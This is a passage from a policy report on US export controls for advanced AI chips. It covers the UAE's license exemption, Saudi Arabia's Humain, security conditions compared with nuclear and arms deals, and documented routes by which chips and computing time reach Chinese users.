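| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | yes | yes | excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grant recipients |
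| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | yes | no | expires April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | yes | yes | no expiry date |

The other sensitive goods include some military equipment, satellites and thermal cameras. Exporters can send them under an existing exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization.

A shipment of chips qualifies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Core42, which runs G42's cloud business, can import 5,000 chips for its own use. If it wants to install 500 of them for Adnoc, the state oil company, it needs a license, because approval of the government does not extend to companies the government owns. A trader that buys or handles the chips along the way need not be on the list. The rule does not specify whether someone who only rents time on Core42's chips over a network counts as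 an end user.

The rule does not limit how many chips an approved entity can import, which makes it much more generous than the November authorizations. Separate restrictions on dangerous uses and blacklisted users still apply. The Emirati armed forces now have more secure access to American AI chips than G42 does, because their approval has no expiry date. The exemption also lets the American companies expand in Abu Dhabi without waiting months for each license. BIS expects the whole rule to save only about 50 license applications a year, but a single application can cover thousands of chips.

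Other companies can ask to join the list. Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. This procedure is faster than ordinary chip licensing, but it gives no formal role to the Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licenses and could raise technical or military objections.

MGX, Abu Dhabi's investor in OpenAI, is not on the list, but BIS said it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. BIS did not explain why it singled out the company.

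### G42's April deadline

G42 and Core42 keep their approval after April 6 if they become "U.S. companies" by then. Otherwise, they have to apply through the same procedure as everyone else. The rule does not define the term. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets it as requiring U.S. headquarters, but it could also mean American ownership.

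G42 has considered meeting the stricter version. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 had also begun to expand in the United States before the rule came out. In May, Core42 rented 20 megawatts in a Minneapolis office building, according to Bloomberg Government's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026), but the lease does not make Core42 an American company.

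If Epoch AI's dates are right, G42 could fill the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE before its approval expires, but most of the chips for the remaining 800 would arrive after the deadline. Oracle and OpenAI are on the American list, so they could import those chips themselves and install them in G42's halls. The deadline therefore threatens Emirati ownership of the chips more than the campus's supply of them.

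G42 could also apply again, and it would have a strong case. In April 2026 the State Department acknowledged its progress on security and promised "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). But that promise depended on demonstrable compliance, and a new application would give Washington another chance to ask for something.

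Selling a majority of G42 to American owners would secure the chips, but the UAE would give up much of the control it hoped to gain from them. Abu Dhabi would keep the land, the power supply and perhaps a large minority stake in G42, the company that was supposed to make the UAE an AI power in its own right.

### The stablecoin dispute

The argument about whether the UAE earned its access centers on MGX's $2 billion investment in Binance. MGX made the investment using USD1, a stablecoin from the Trump-linked company World Liberty Financial. A stablecoin is a digital token that is supposed to stay worth a fixed amount, in this case one dollar. World Liberty announced the use of USD1 two weeks before the campus launch.

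A stablecoin issuer sells tokens for dollars and invests those dollars, usually in US government debt. It keeps the interest these investments earn until holders redeem the tokens. At 4%, reserves of $2 billion earn $80 million a year. MGX could therefore benefit World Liberty substantially without making a gift or buying its shares.

In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported a more direct link. A company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million, four days before Trump's inauguration. Tahnoon, who controlled G42, had therefore paid for almost half of a business partly owned by Trump's family, and Trump's administration would decide whether G42 got the chips it wanted.

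Senator Elizabeth Warren called this corruption and demanded that the administration reverse its decision to sell chips to the UAE. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, where she is the senior Democrat, compiled a list of American favors to the UAE. One item is the end of the diffusion rule. The staff say this change allowed the UAE to receive three or four times as many advanced chips as before. It is weaker evidence of corruption than the other items because it helped most of the world, and the UAE still needed licenses afterward.

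Trump said he did not know about the stake and that his sons handled the business. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and World Liberty said its deal had nothing to do with chips. G42, Core42's parent company, credited its July approval to years of engagement with several US administrations and to work by the UAE and industry. BIS officially cited the UAE's defense partnership with the United States, its help against Iran, its export-control system and over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in America.

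The chronology partly supports the official explanation. G42 removed its Chinese equipment and Microsoft obtained its first UAE licenses under President Biden, before World Liberty issued any stablecoin. But the terms improved greatly after Trump took office, and a president with a financial interest in the other side's investments has a conflict of interest even if nobody agreed on a trade. The special treatment of MGX is the hardest part to defend, because MGX had used the stablecoin and BIS did not explain why it favored the company. BIS also did not ask for public comments before issuing the rule, because export-control rules are exempt from the public-comment requirement.

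### Humain's plans and its chips

Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, launched Humain in May 2025 and chairs it. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns the company. In October 2025 the state oil company, Aramco, signed a preliminary agreement to take a significant minority stake. Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity by 2030, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*.

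Its main announcements with American partners are:

| Partner | Plan | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | up to 500 MW over five years, worth up to $10 billion | May 2025 |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW of inference chips, starting in 2026 | October 2025 |
| Nvidia | 600,000 chips | November 2025 |
| xAI | a 500 MW data center with Nvidia chips | November 2025 |
| Amazon | up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh | November 2025 |
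| AMD and Cisco | a joint venture of up to 1 GW by 2030 | November 2025 |
| Nvidia | around 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 MW | October 2026 |

If all 600,000 Nvidia chips were GB300s, they would need almost 1.9 gigawatts, Humain's entire target for 2030. The AMD, Cisco and Qualcomm projects would add over a gigawatt. Some of these plans probably overlap, and Humain said part of the Nvidia order was for sites in the United States, where it needs no export license. Even so, Humain would have to build well beyond its target to give all its partners what the announcements suggest.

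In February 2026, Humain said it had invested $3 billion in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is supposed to be the main user of the 500-megawatt site. The investment may make xAI more willing to come, so xAI's interest is weaker evidence that Saudi Arabia is a good place to rent computing power.

The number of chips Humain is allowed to import has grown, but from a low base. The initial plan was for 18,000 GB300s, and the November 2025 authorization almost doubled that number (Phenomenal World, 2026).

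The October 2026 program with Nvidia is the best guide to what Humain will install soon. Hancock reports that it starts in the last quarter of 2026 and has several phases, with larger deployments planned from mid-2027. Its 84 megawatts for 27,000 GPUs works out to 3.1 kilowatts each, the same as the earlier estimate for a GB300. The program therefore looks like a delayed use of the 2025 authorization, and it would fit within the authorization's limit of 35,000.

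These 27,000 chips are 4.5% of the 600,000, and it is unclear how many are already running. The deployments planned for mid-2027 will exceed the original authorization, so Humain will need further approval from Washington to carry them out.

### Why Riyadh still needs a license

Saudi Arabia remains in the missile-technology group that the UAE left in July, so BIS still requires a license for advanced chips there. The UAE rule does not mention Saudi Arabia, but its reasons for helping the UAE suggest where Saudi Arabia falls short.

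Money is probably not the main difference. Saudi Arabia has pledged to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States, and IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) reported that the UAE has promised $1.4 trillion. Military ties do not explain much either, since Trump made Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally in November 2025. However, BIS specifically credited the UAE with a key role in this year's American operation against Iran.

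The UAE's longer record of controlling technology is a better explanation. BIS called it a regional leader in strategic trade controls and stations an export-control officer there. G42 began removing its Chinese equipment in 2023, before Humain existed, and had a security system for American chips running by April 2026. Saudi Arabia has kept closer links with Chinese technology companies. Huawei runs a cloud region in the kingdom, and Aramco said in early 2025 that it was using DeepSeek's models in its Dammam data center. A Chinese cloud company operating nearby makes American officials more cautious, though using a downloaded Chinese model does not give China access to American chips.

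The difference in status also affects where American companies build. Amazon and xAI can bring chips into Abu Dhabi without a license, but they need one for the projects they have announced in Saudi Arabia. When chips are scarce, a company tends to send them where it can install them first. Saudi Arabia therefore has a reason to seek a similar rule, and the United States has a reason to withhold one until Humain offers security that BIS can check.

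## Security conditions on exported chips, compared with nuclear and arms deals

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attaches security conditions to many chip exports so that foreign data centers don't supply Chinese companies or hostile armies with American computing power. The US government has attached similar conditions to exports of arms and nuclear fuel for decades. Chip deals lack the published minimum legal conditions and regular international inspections that nuclear deals have, and a customer can misuse a chip without moving it.

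### The conditions and who checks them

The fullest public list of conditions comes from a program that BIS created in October 2024 for data centers in countries where chip exports needed a license, such as the Gulf states. BIS examines an operator in advance and can name it a "validated end user", which may then import chips without a license for each shipment. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes that the program is voluntary. BIS expected only about ten applications, according to the Federal Register (2024).

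All the conditions below except the last come from this program:

| Condition | What it demands | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | restricted entry, with measures such as round-the-clock monitoring | operator, US officials on visits |
| Personnel vetting | a staff security plan, no access for people working for blacklisted organizations | operator |
| Customer screening | a list of current and potential customers | US agencies, before approval |
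| Limits on remote users | no computing power above a set amount for countries or organizations of concern | operator, from its usage logs |
| Cybersecurity | a plan that follows US standards, with logging and incident reports | operator, sometimes an outside monitor |
| Inventory reports | chips received, current customers and what they use the chips for, every six months | BIS |
| Inspections | access for US officials to the site and its records | BIS |
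| Limits on resale | no transfer to another company or an unapproved site without permission | BIS, from reports and visits |
| US-operated zone | an American company runs the machines and controls the administrator accounts | the American company |

The operator must also keep Chinese equipment out of the data center, and its government must give the U.S. government assurances about safe use. According to BIS, the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce decide together who joins or leaves the list.

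If an operator breaks any of the program's conditions, US officials can change, suspend or revoke its status. This stops license-free imports, but chips already installed keep running. BIS can also fine the company or put it on the Entity List, its blacklist, which would cut off legal supplies of spare parts. In a US-operated zone, such as the parts of the Abu Dhabi campus that OpenAI and Oracle are to run, the operator is an American company that US courts can punish directly.

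An operator can lose its validated status without breaching the conditions. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end that status for Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China, which the companies held under an older branch of the same program. BIS had changed its policy and did not accuse either company of a breach.

Most of the checks start from the operator's own records. An inspector can compare an inventory report with the serial numbers in the racks, but will find it much harder to tell whether a listed customer is renting chips for somebody else.

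### Chips for China and its companies

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The exporter must send every shipment through an independent laboratory in the United States, which tests a sample to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the deal, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. The test prevents a company from shipping a better chip under an H200 label, but it can't show what happens to the chips after they arrive.

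BIS relies on promises and disclosures. The exporter must describe the Chinese buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers. It must also name any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and any whose parent company is based in one of them. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. BIS says it will check these statements by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule sets no schedule of visits.

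Another condition protects American supply by capping a chip model's exports to China at half of what the company has shipped to US customers, measured in computing power. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s in the United States, for example, it can send up to 500,000 to China.

In November 2026 the US government extended the conditions to Chinese companies that rent chips elsewhere. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license to supply any data center worldwide that they know will provide significant computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get a license. Owners and operators that already had such customers when the rule took effect on November 19 have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts recommendation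 systems that online shops and social networks use.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data center or several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

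DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, on chips about as fast as the H100. The same run would take about five months on 750 chips. V3 is far behind today's best models, so the threshold restricts frontier training, but still leaves room to train useful models without a license.

The November rule also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips go to a US-headquartered company and the exporter reports the shipment. It formally repealed the diffusion rule. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower export-control status, which gives their governments a reason to watch local data centers themselves.

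### Published terms and secret ones

The 2024 program, the January and November 2026 rules, and the July 2026 rule for the UAE are public, but the conditions in individual licenses are mostly secret because US law treats license information as confidential. Outsiders therefore know more about the security terms for H200s going to China than about those for the GB300s that the US government approved for G42 and Humain in November 2025.

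The agreement between Microsoft and G42, one of the most important precedents, is also secret. Microsoft (2024) called it the first binding agreement of its kind and said both governments had been closely involved. In a later post, Microsoft says it covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer screening. The company says both partners must meet or exceed US standards in these areas, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the terms.

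Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that the company could seek damages from G42 in a London arbitration court if G42 broke its promises. The option of arbitration gives the agreement some force outside Emirati courts, but it leaves enforcement to Microsoft, which owns part of G42 and would have to accuse its partner.

G42 applies the conditions on its American chips through a set of procedures and technical controls it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. G42 says these include restricted access, staff screening, continuous logging and the separation of regulated systems from others, based on a US government cybersecurity standard. It also plans a system to show where each chip is and who is authorized to use it, and cryptographic tracking of how much computing its clusters perform. According to Bloomberg Government, the State Department said in April 2026 that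 the environment was operational but that G42 and its partners were still exploring the chip-location system.

A smaller Saudi project has gone further in using outside monitors. The King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) runs American chips in its Shaheen III supercomputer under individually negotiated license conditions and uses a security consultant that the Commerce Department approved. The university adapted a committee that has reviewed research projects since 2009 and added end-use screening and controls on AI models.

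Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) presents KAUST and G42 as proof that strict security and fast research are compatible. The firm discloses that it is KAUST's consultant, that its staff helped design G42's environment while at another firm, and that it wants such outside monitors to become a permanent part of chip exports. Its best evidence is that KAUST's Shaheen III supercomputer opened on schedule and ranks 22nd in the world. This shows that the conditions are workable, but nobody has published an audit that tests whether they would catch a determined cheat. The firm also concedes that both projects had years of preparation and support from heads of state, which most buyers won't have.

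### What remains when shipments need no license

BIS writes most of its conditions into licenses, so exempting a buyer from licensing can remove them. Under the 2024 program, the conditions on a chip end once it no longer needs a license for its destination. BIS's general licensing rules contain a similar clause. The security and reporting terms in G42's November 2025 license may therefore have lapsed when the July 2026 rule took effect, although G42 could still follow them voluntarily or under its other agreements.

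Some legal duties remain, such as obeying BIS's bans on supplying weapons programs and blacklisted users. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises exporters to continue screening buyers and uses and to keep records. These duties fall mainly on the exporter, which knows much less than the data center's operator about who logs in.

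The November remote-access rule partly fills that gap. It belongs to the same group of end-use rules, so it should also apply to G42 and the approved American companies in Abu Dhabi. If Core42 rents computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a license, even though its chips arrived without one.

Terms between the US and UAE governments also remain in place, including the State Department's demand for demonstrable compliance. The two governments have described their May 2025 AI agreement but do not seem to have published its full text. The US export control officer stationed in the UAE also works with local authorities to watch for diversion, according to the Federal Register.

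G42's strongest incentive to let inspectors in is probably the need to keep receiving chips after its approval expires in April 2027, a deadline the approved American companies do not have. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) reports that BIS will consider an applicant's compliance record but has not explained what an application must contain.

### How many checks BIS can make

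The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had roughly 600 employees in 2024 for all its work, from licensing machine tools to investigating smugglers. About a dozen export control officers worked abroad, and for years a single officer covered most of Southeast Asia. In fiscal year 2023, BIS completed a record of about 1,500 end-use checks across all types of controlled exports. In these checks, an official visits a buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as promised.

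A small team of inspectors could count 35,000 GB300s at one large campus in a few days, because at 72 to a rack they fill only 486 racks. Counting the same number spread over 200 rented server rooms in several countries would take months. At any site, checking how the chips are used takes longer than counting them, because someone must examine logs and trace who owns the customers.

BIS needs the host government's cooperation for these visits. Under an October 2022 policy, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which takes away license exemptions. After another 60 days, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List. This deters open refusal but does little about an operator that admits inspectors and shows them false records.

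BIS has requested 370 more enforcement positions, which would help, but the November rule will increase the work because it covers data centers everywhere and adds a license requirement for five countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and left BIS to carry it out, according to a BIS statement (2026). Companies will have to do much of the screening themselves, and they may get less help with it. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry.

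### How nuclear cooperation agreements work

Before an American company can export a reactor or its fuel, the United States and the buyer's government need an agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Congress tightened the law in 1978, four years after India tested a nuclear device. India had made the device's plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water.

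The law now sets minimum terms for every agreement. A partner without nuclear weapons must open all its nuclear material to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), not just what it bought from the United States. It must physically protect the US-supplied material and may not use it for explosives or any military purpose. It also needs US consent before it passes the material to another country, enriches it or reprocesses it (which separates plutonium from used fuel). These terms extend to plutonium that a supplied reactor produces. If the partner tests a nuclear device or breaks off IAEA inspections, the United States can demand everything back.

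Congress gets the text and has about three months in session to block it. If the president wants to waive one of the minimum terms, Congress has to vote in favor.

The IAEA accounts for nuclear material by having each site declare how much it holds, then sending inspectors to measure samples, count fuel assemblies, and install seals and cameras. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. For freshly separated plutonium, they aim to detect a loss within a month. The agency makes around 3,000 inspections and other visits a year at more than 1,300 sites. That is twice as many visits as BIS made for all controlled exports in its record year.

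In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the UAE went further than U.S. law requires by promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory. The United States can end cooperation if the UAE breaks this promise, which American officials call the gold standard. In return, the UAE got the right to ask for new terms if Washington gave a neighbor a better deal. The agreement helped make the Barakah nuclear plant possible, because the plant's South Korean reactors contain American technology. Saudi Arabia, which completed its own nuclear negotiations with Washington in November 2025, had long resisted making the same promise.

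Even these terms depend on whether the supplier will enforce them and whether the buyer can go elsewhere. After the 1978 law, the United States stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur plant, and France took over in 1982.

### Arms monitoring and the F-35

US law forbids foreign governments to pass American weapons to anyone else without US consent, and restricts their use to purposes such as self-defense. Since 1996, the law has also required a program to monitor the weapons after delivery. The Pentagon's program, Golden Sentry, covers weapons that the US government sells. For sensitive items such as Stinger missiles, American embassy staff visit the storage sites and compare serial numbers with their records. The State Department's program, Blue Lantern, makes a few hundred checks a year on sales by private companies.

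These programs also miss things. In 2019 CNN reported that Saudi and Emirati forces had passed American armored vehicles to militias in Yemen. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found that inventories were overdue for $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely monitored weapons that Ukraine had received. The war had made inspection visits difficult, and a war in the Gulf could do the same at data centers there.

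The UAE's attempt to buy F-35 fighter jets stalled partly because it found the US conditions too intrusive. In November 2020, two months after the UAE established relations with Israel, the Trump administration told Congress it would sell the country 50 of the aircraft for about $10 billion. The Biden administration continued the talks but wanted limits on how the UAE used the jets, and worried that China could collect data on them through the Huawei equipment in Emirati mobile networks. In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, restrictions on its sovereign use of the aircraft, and cost. That month it ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. A senior Emirati official told Reuters in 2024 that the country did not expect to reopen the talks.

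G42 accepted a similar demand to remove Huawei equipment in exchange for chips. Replacing one company's servers is easier than rebuilding national phone networks, and no French company sells a substitute for Nvidia's best chips. The United States therefore has more leverage in chip talks than it had over the jets, at least while Huawei has few chips to spare.

### Where the comparison breaks down

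| | Reactor fuel | F-35s | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in an Emirati deal | 241 fuel assemblies per Barakah reactor | 50 aircraft | up to 500,000 a year |
| Working life | about four to five years in the reactor | decades | about four years at the frontier, longer for other work |
| What the buyer needs later | new fuel about every 18 months | constant supply of parts and software | repairs, updates and the next generation |
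| Can an outsider use it from abroad? | no | no | yes |

The inventories and surprise visits used in the nuclear and arms systems would work at a large data center, even with so many chips, because chips have serial numbers and sit in racks. Limits on resale and a resident inspector would also carry over. Seals and cameras could show that nobody has removed a rack.

The bigger difference is that chips can be used remotely. If inspectors find all of a reactor's fuel in place, they know nobody is making a bomb with it elsewhere. But they could find all 35,000 of a data center's chips in their racks even if 1,000 of them had been used all spring to train a model for a blacklisted company. Inspectors would need the job logs, a way to confirm that the operator had not edited them, and the real identity of each customer. Reports every six months are also too infrequent, since a DeepSeek V3-sized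 training run on 750 chips could start and finish between two reports.

The right to demand return loses most of its value for chips, because taking back a shipment would end its future use but not erase the models already trained on it. Nuclear law deals with a similar problem by controlling the plutonium produced from the fuel as well as the fuel itself, and BIS's January 2026 limit on transferring model weights takes the same approach. But model weights are harder to control than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, because an engineer can copy them onto a few drives and leave the originals in place.

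Chip buyers depend on their supplier less than buyers of fighter jets do. An air force that lost American support would soon have trouble flying its F-35s, while a data center operator that broke its promises could keep running its chips for years, replacing failures from a stock of spares. Washington has more leverage over buyers that want to stay near the frontier, because chips age quickly and these buyers have to return for every new generation. A ministry that only needs to run finished models can wait much longer. Alvarez & Marsal report that a sponsor of the Chip Security Act has suggested chips that stop working unless the owner renews a cryptographic license. Chips would then be more like fuel, which buyers need to keep getting from a supplier, but the bill does not require such licenses, and many buyers would see them as a threat to their sovereignty.

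Chip deals also have no real equivalent to the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium. The closest would be a promise to run finished models but never train frontier ones. A state can prove it has no enrichment plant, but the chips that run chatbots can also train models, so inspectors would have to monitor their use continuously.

The legal structure may be the most useful thing to copy. Congress could set minimum security terms for large chip exports, require the president to publish each agreement, and put exceptions to a vote. Sensitive details, such as a site's layout, could stay secret, as they do in nuclear deals. The terms would also have to keep applying if the chips no longer needed a license. Such a law would slow some deals, but a buyer in Riyadh could see what it has to do to get the treatment that Abu Dhabi received. BIS and monitors that the operators may be paying would still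 do the checks, because no international agency inspects data centers.

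## How chips and know-how could reach excluded users: Southeast Asia and the Gulf

A Chinese company that can't legally buy the best American chips may still benefit from them in four ways. A trader can resell chips to it, a data center abroad can rent it computing time, a thief can copy the weights of a finished model, and engineers can pass on designs or skills. Prosecutors and researchers have documented a lot of resale, mostly through Southeast Asia. No public smuggling case involves the large Gulf campuses, but few of their chips have arrived yet.

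| Risk | What the excluded user gains | How visible it is | What is documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale of chips | the machines themselves | fairly visible: racks go missing and trade records disagree | cases involving about 157,000 chips, most of them unproven in court |
| Remote rental | computing time, and models trained with it | visible only in contracts and usage logs | widely reported and mostly lawful until November 2026 |
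| Theft of model weights | a finished model, for good | hard to notice, because the original stays in place | leaks through customers and researchers |
| Transfer of skills or designs | the ability to build better chips, clusters or weapons | nearly invisible | a conviction in California and a disputed intelligence report about G42 |

### How Southeast Asia became a hub

Singapore was the region's first data-center hub, thanks to its undersea cables, banks and reliable courts. By 2019 data centers used about 7% of its electricity, and the government stopped approving new ones until 2022. Developers moved across the strait to Johor, the southernmost state on the Malaysian peninsula, which has cheaper land and power and is close enough to serve Singapore's customers without noticeable delay. The market researcher DC Byte put Johor's capacity at about 10 megawatts in 2021 and more than 1,000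 in 2024, although the later figure includes planned sites.

The Indonesian island of Batam is also close to Singapore, while Jakarta and Bangkok have large domestic markets. Thailand offers long tax holidays for data centers, and TikTok promised in 2025 to invest $8.8 billion there.

Chinese demand sped up this growth. After the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, Chinese developers looked for American chips in nearby countries that could still import them. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes this as a loophole that Washington is now trying to close.

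### Renting chips without moving them

Renting chips remotely has been simple. A company without Chinese owners imports the chips into Malaysia or Indonesia and installs them in a local data center. A Chinese developer then rents some of the capacity, sends its training job over the network and receives the finished model, while the chips stay where the exporter said they would be.

Renting chips remotely was usually legal because US rules controlled who received the chips, not who used them over a network. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) still described such rental as generally permitted if the customer was not under sanctions and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose, such as weapons development. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asia. That month The Wall Street Journal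 described a smaller case, in which the Shanghai start-up INF Tech had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data center owned by the Indonesian telecom company Indosat.

Each of those chips is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the Jakarta cluster equals roughly 5,800 H100s. The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires a license above the equivalent of about 750 H100s, so a deal of this size now needs one. BIS will judge applications case by case. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals were legal, so an operator that relied on the old reading can't be sure that BIS won't challenge its past contracts.

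The rule's exemption for recommendation systems still lets ByteDance, for example, use American chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok users.

According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), American companies that file monthly reports are exempt from the rule's new license requirement for chips going to Thailand and four other countries. In *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), The Nation Thailand expects this to raise costs for Thai data centers and favor American cloud companies. The US government may welcome that, but it is a setback for the Thai government, which wants domestic ownership.

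### Chinese subsidiaries and the May 2026 guidance

Chinese companies have also bought chips through their own foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company operates. The diffusion rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations in January 2025. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule that May, exporters could not tell whether the 2023 license requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

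BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on May 31, confirmed that the license requirement still applies to overseas subsidiaries of companies from China, Macau, and other countries under a US arms embargo. A Chinese cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary, for example, needs a license for the same chips as its parent in Shenzhen. However, data centers that otherwise follow the rules may keep using and repairing chips they already have "until further notice".

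It is unclear how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries during the year of confusion (NTD, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*). Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) reports a claim of hundreds of thousands. If that claim is right, Chinese companies got more chips this way than through all the documented smuggling cases combined. BIS interprets the rule as having required exporters to get licenses all along, and Crowell & Moring advises companies that may have broken it to consider reporting themselves.

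The guidance applies only to exports from the United States and shipments between other countries, so a Chinese-owned company in the United States can still buy chips there. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some of these companies later leased or sold their chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

### Smuggling cases

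The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office. These are the main American and Asian cases, with chip numbers mostly from Epoch AI:

| Case | Quantity | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees and a contractor (United States) | about 80,000 chips | one guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Megaspeed (Singapore) | about 50,000 chips unaccounted for | US criminal investigation |
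| Two linked fraud cases (Singapore) | about 15,600 chips | three people charged in 2025 |
| Hao Global (Texas) | 1,776 chips | plea deal |
| ALX Solutions (California) | about 1,600 chips | two people charged in 2025 |
| Janford Realtor (Florida) | 400 older chips | four people charged in 2025 |
| Head of a California technology company | servers worth $300 million | arrested in autumn 2026 |
| Keelung case (Taiwan) | 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China | nine people indicted in August 2026 |

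The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer that is not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that three men sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed most of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported in October that a Super Micro contractor had pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. A co-founder of Super Micro pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

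This case also gives reason to doubt simple server counts. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site, but prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, is less clear. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. Some of the missing 50,000 may have been in storage or on their way to another site. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American officials visited Megaspeed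 in Singapore that month with local police.

In February 2026 Singapore's police found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. Megaspeed says it is cooperating with American authorities and has hired a US law firm to count its GPUs. According to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026), Malaysia's trade ministry said in November that it had not cleared the company or its Malaysian subsidiary.

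Investigators are still finding new cases. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports that the servers in that case allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore. *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware) reports charges against a Chinese national over another 917 servers, or about 7,300 chips at the usual eight GPUs per server.

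### Malaysia's permit rule

Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act for anyone who exports American high-performance AI chips from the country or ships them through it. Traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the chips.

The permit rule lets Malaysian prosecutors act under domestic law without proving a violation of American rules. Customs officers have made at least one large seizure, of 30 servers with chips worth $12 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The rule doesn't restrict remote rental, because the chips stay in Malaysia. It also depends partly on traders reporting their own suspicions, which smugglers won't do.

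### How many chips reached China

The main estimates all have wide ranges:

| Source | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100s | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100s | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

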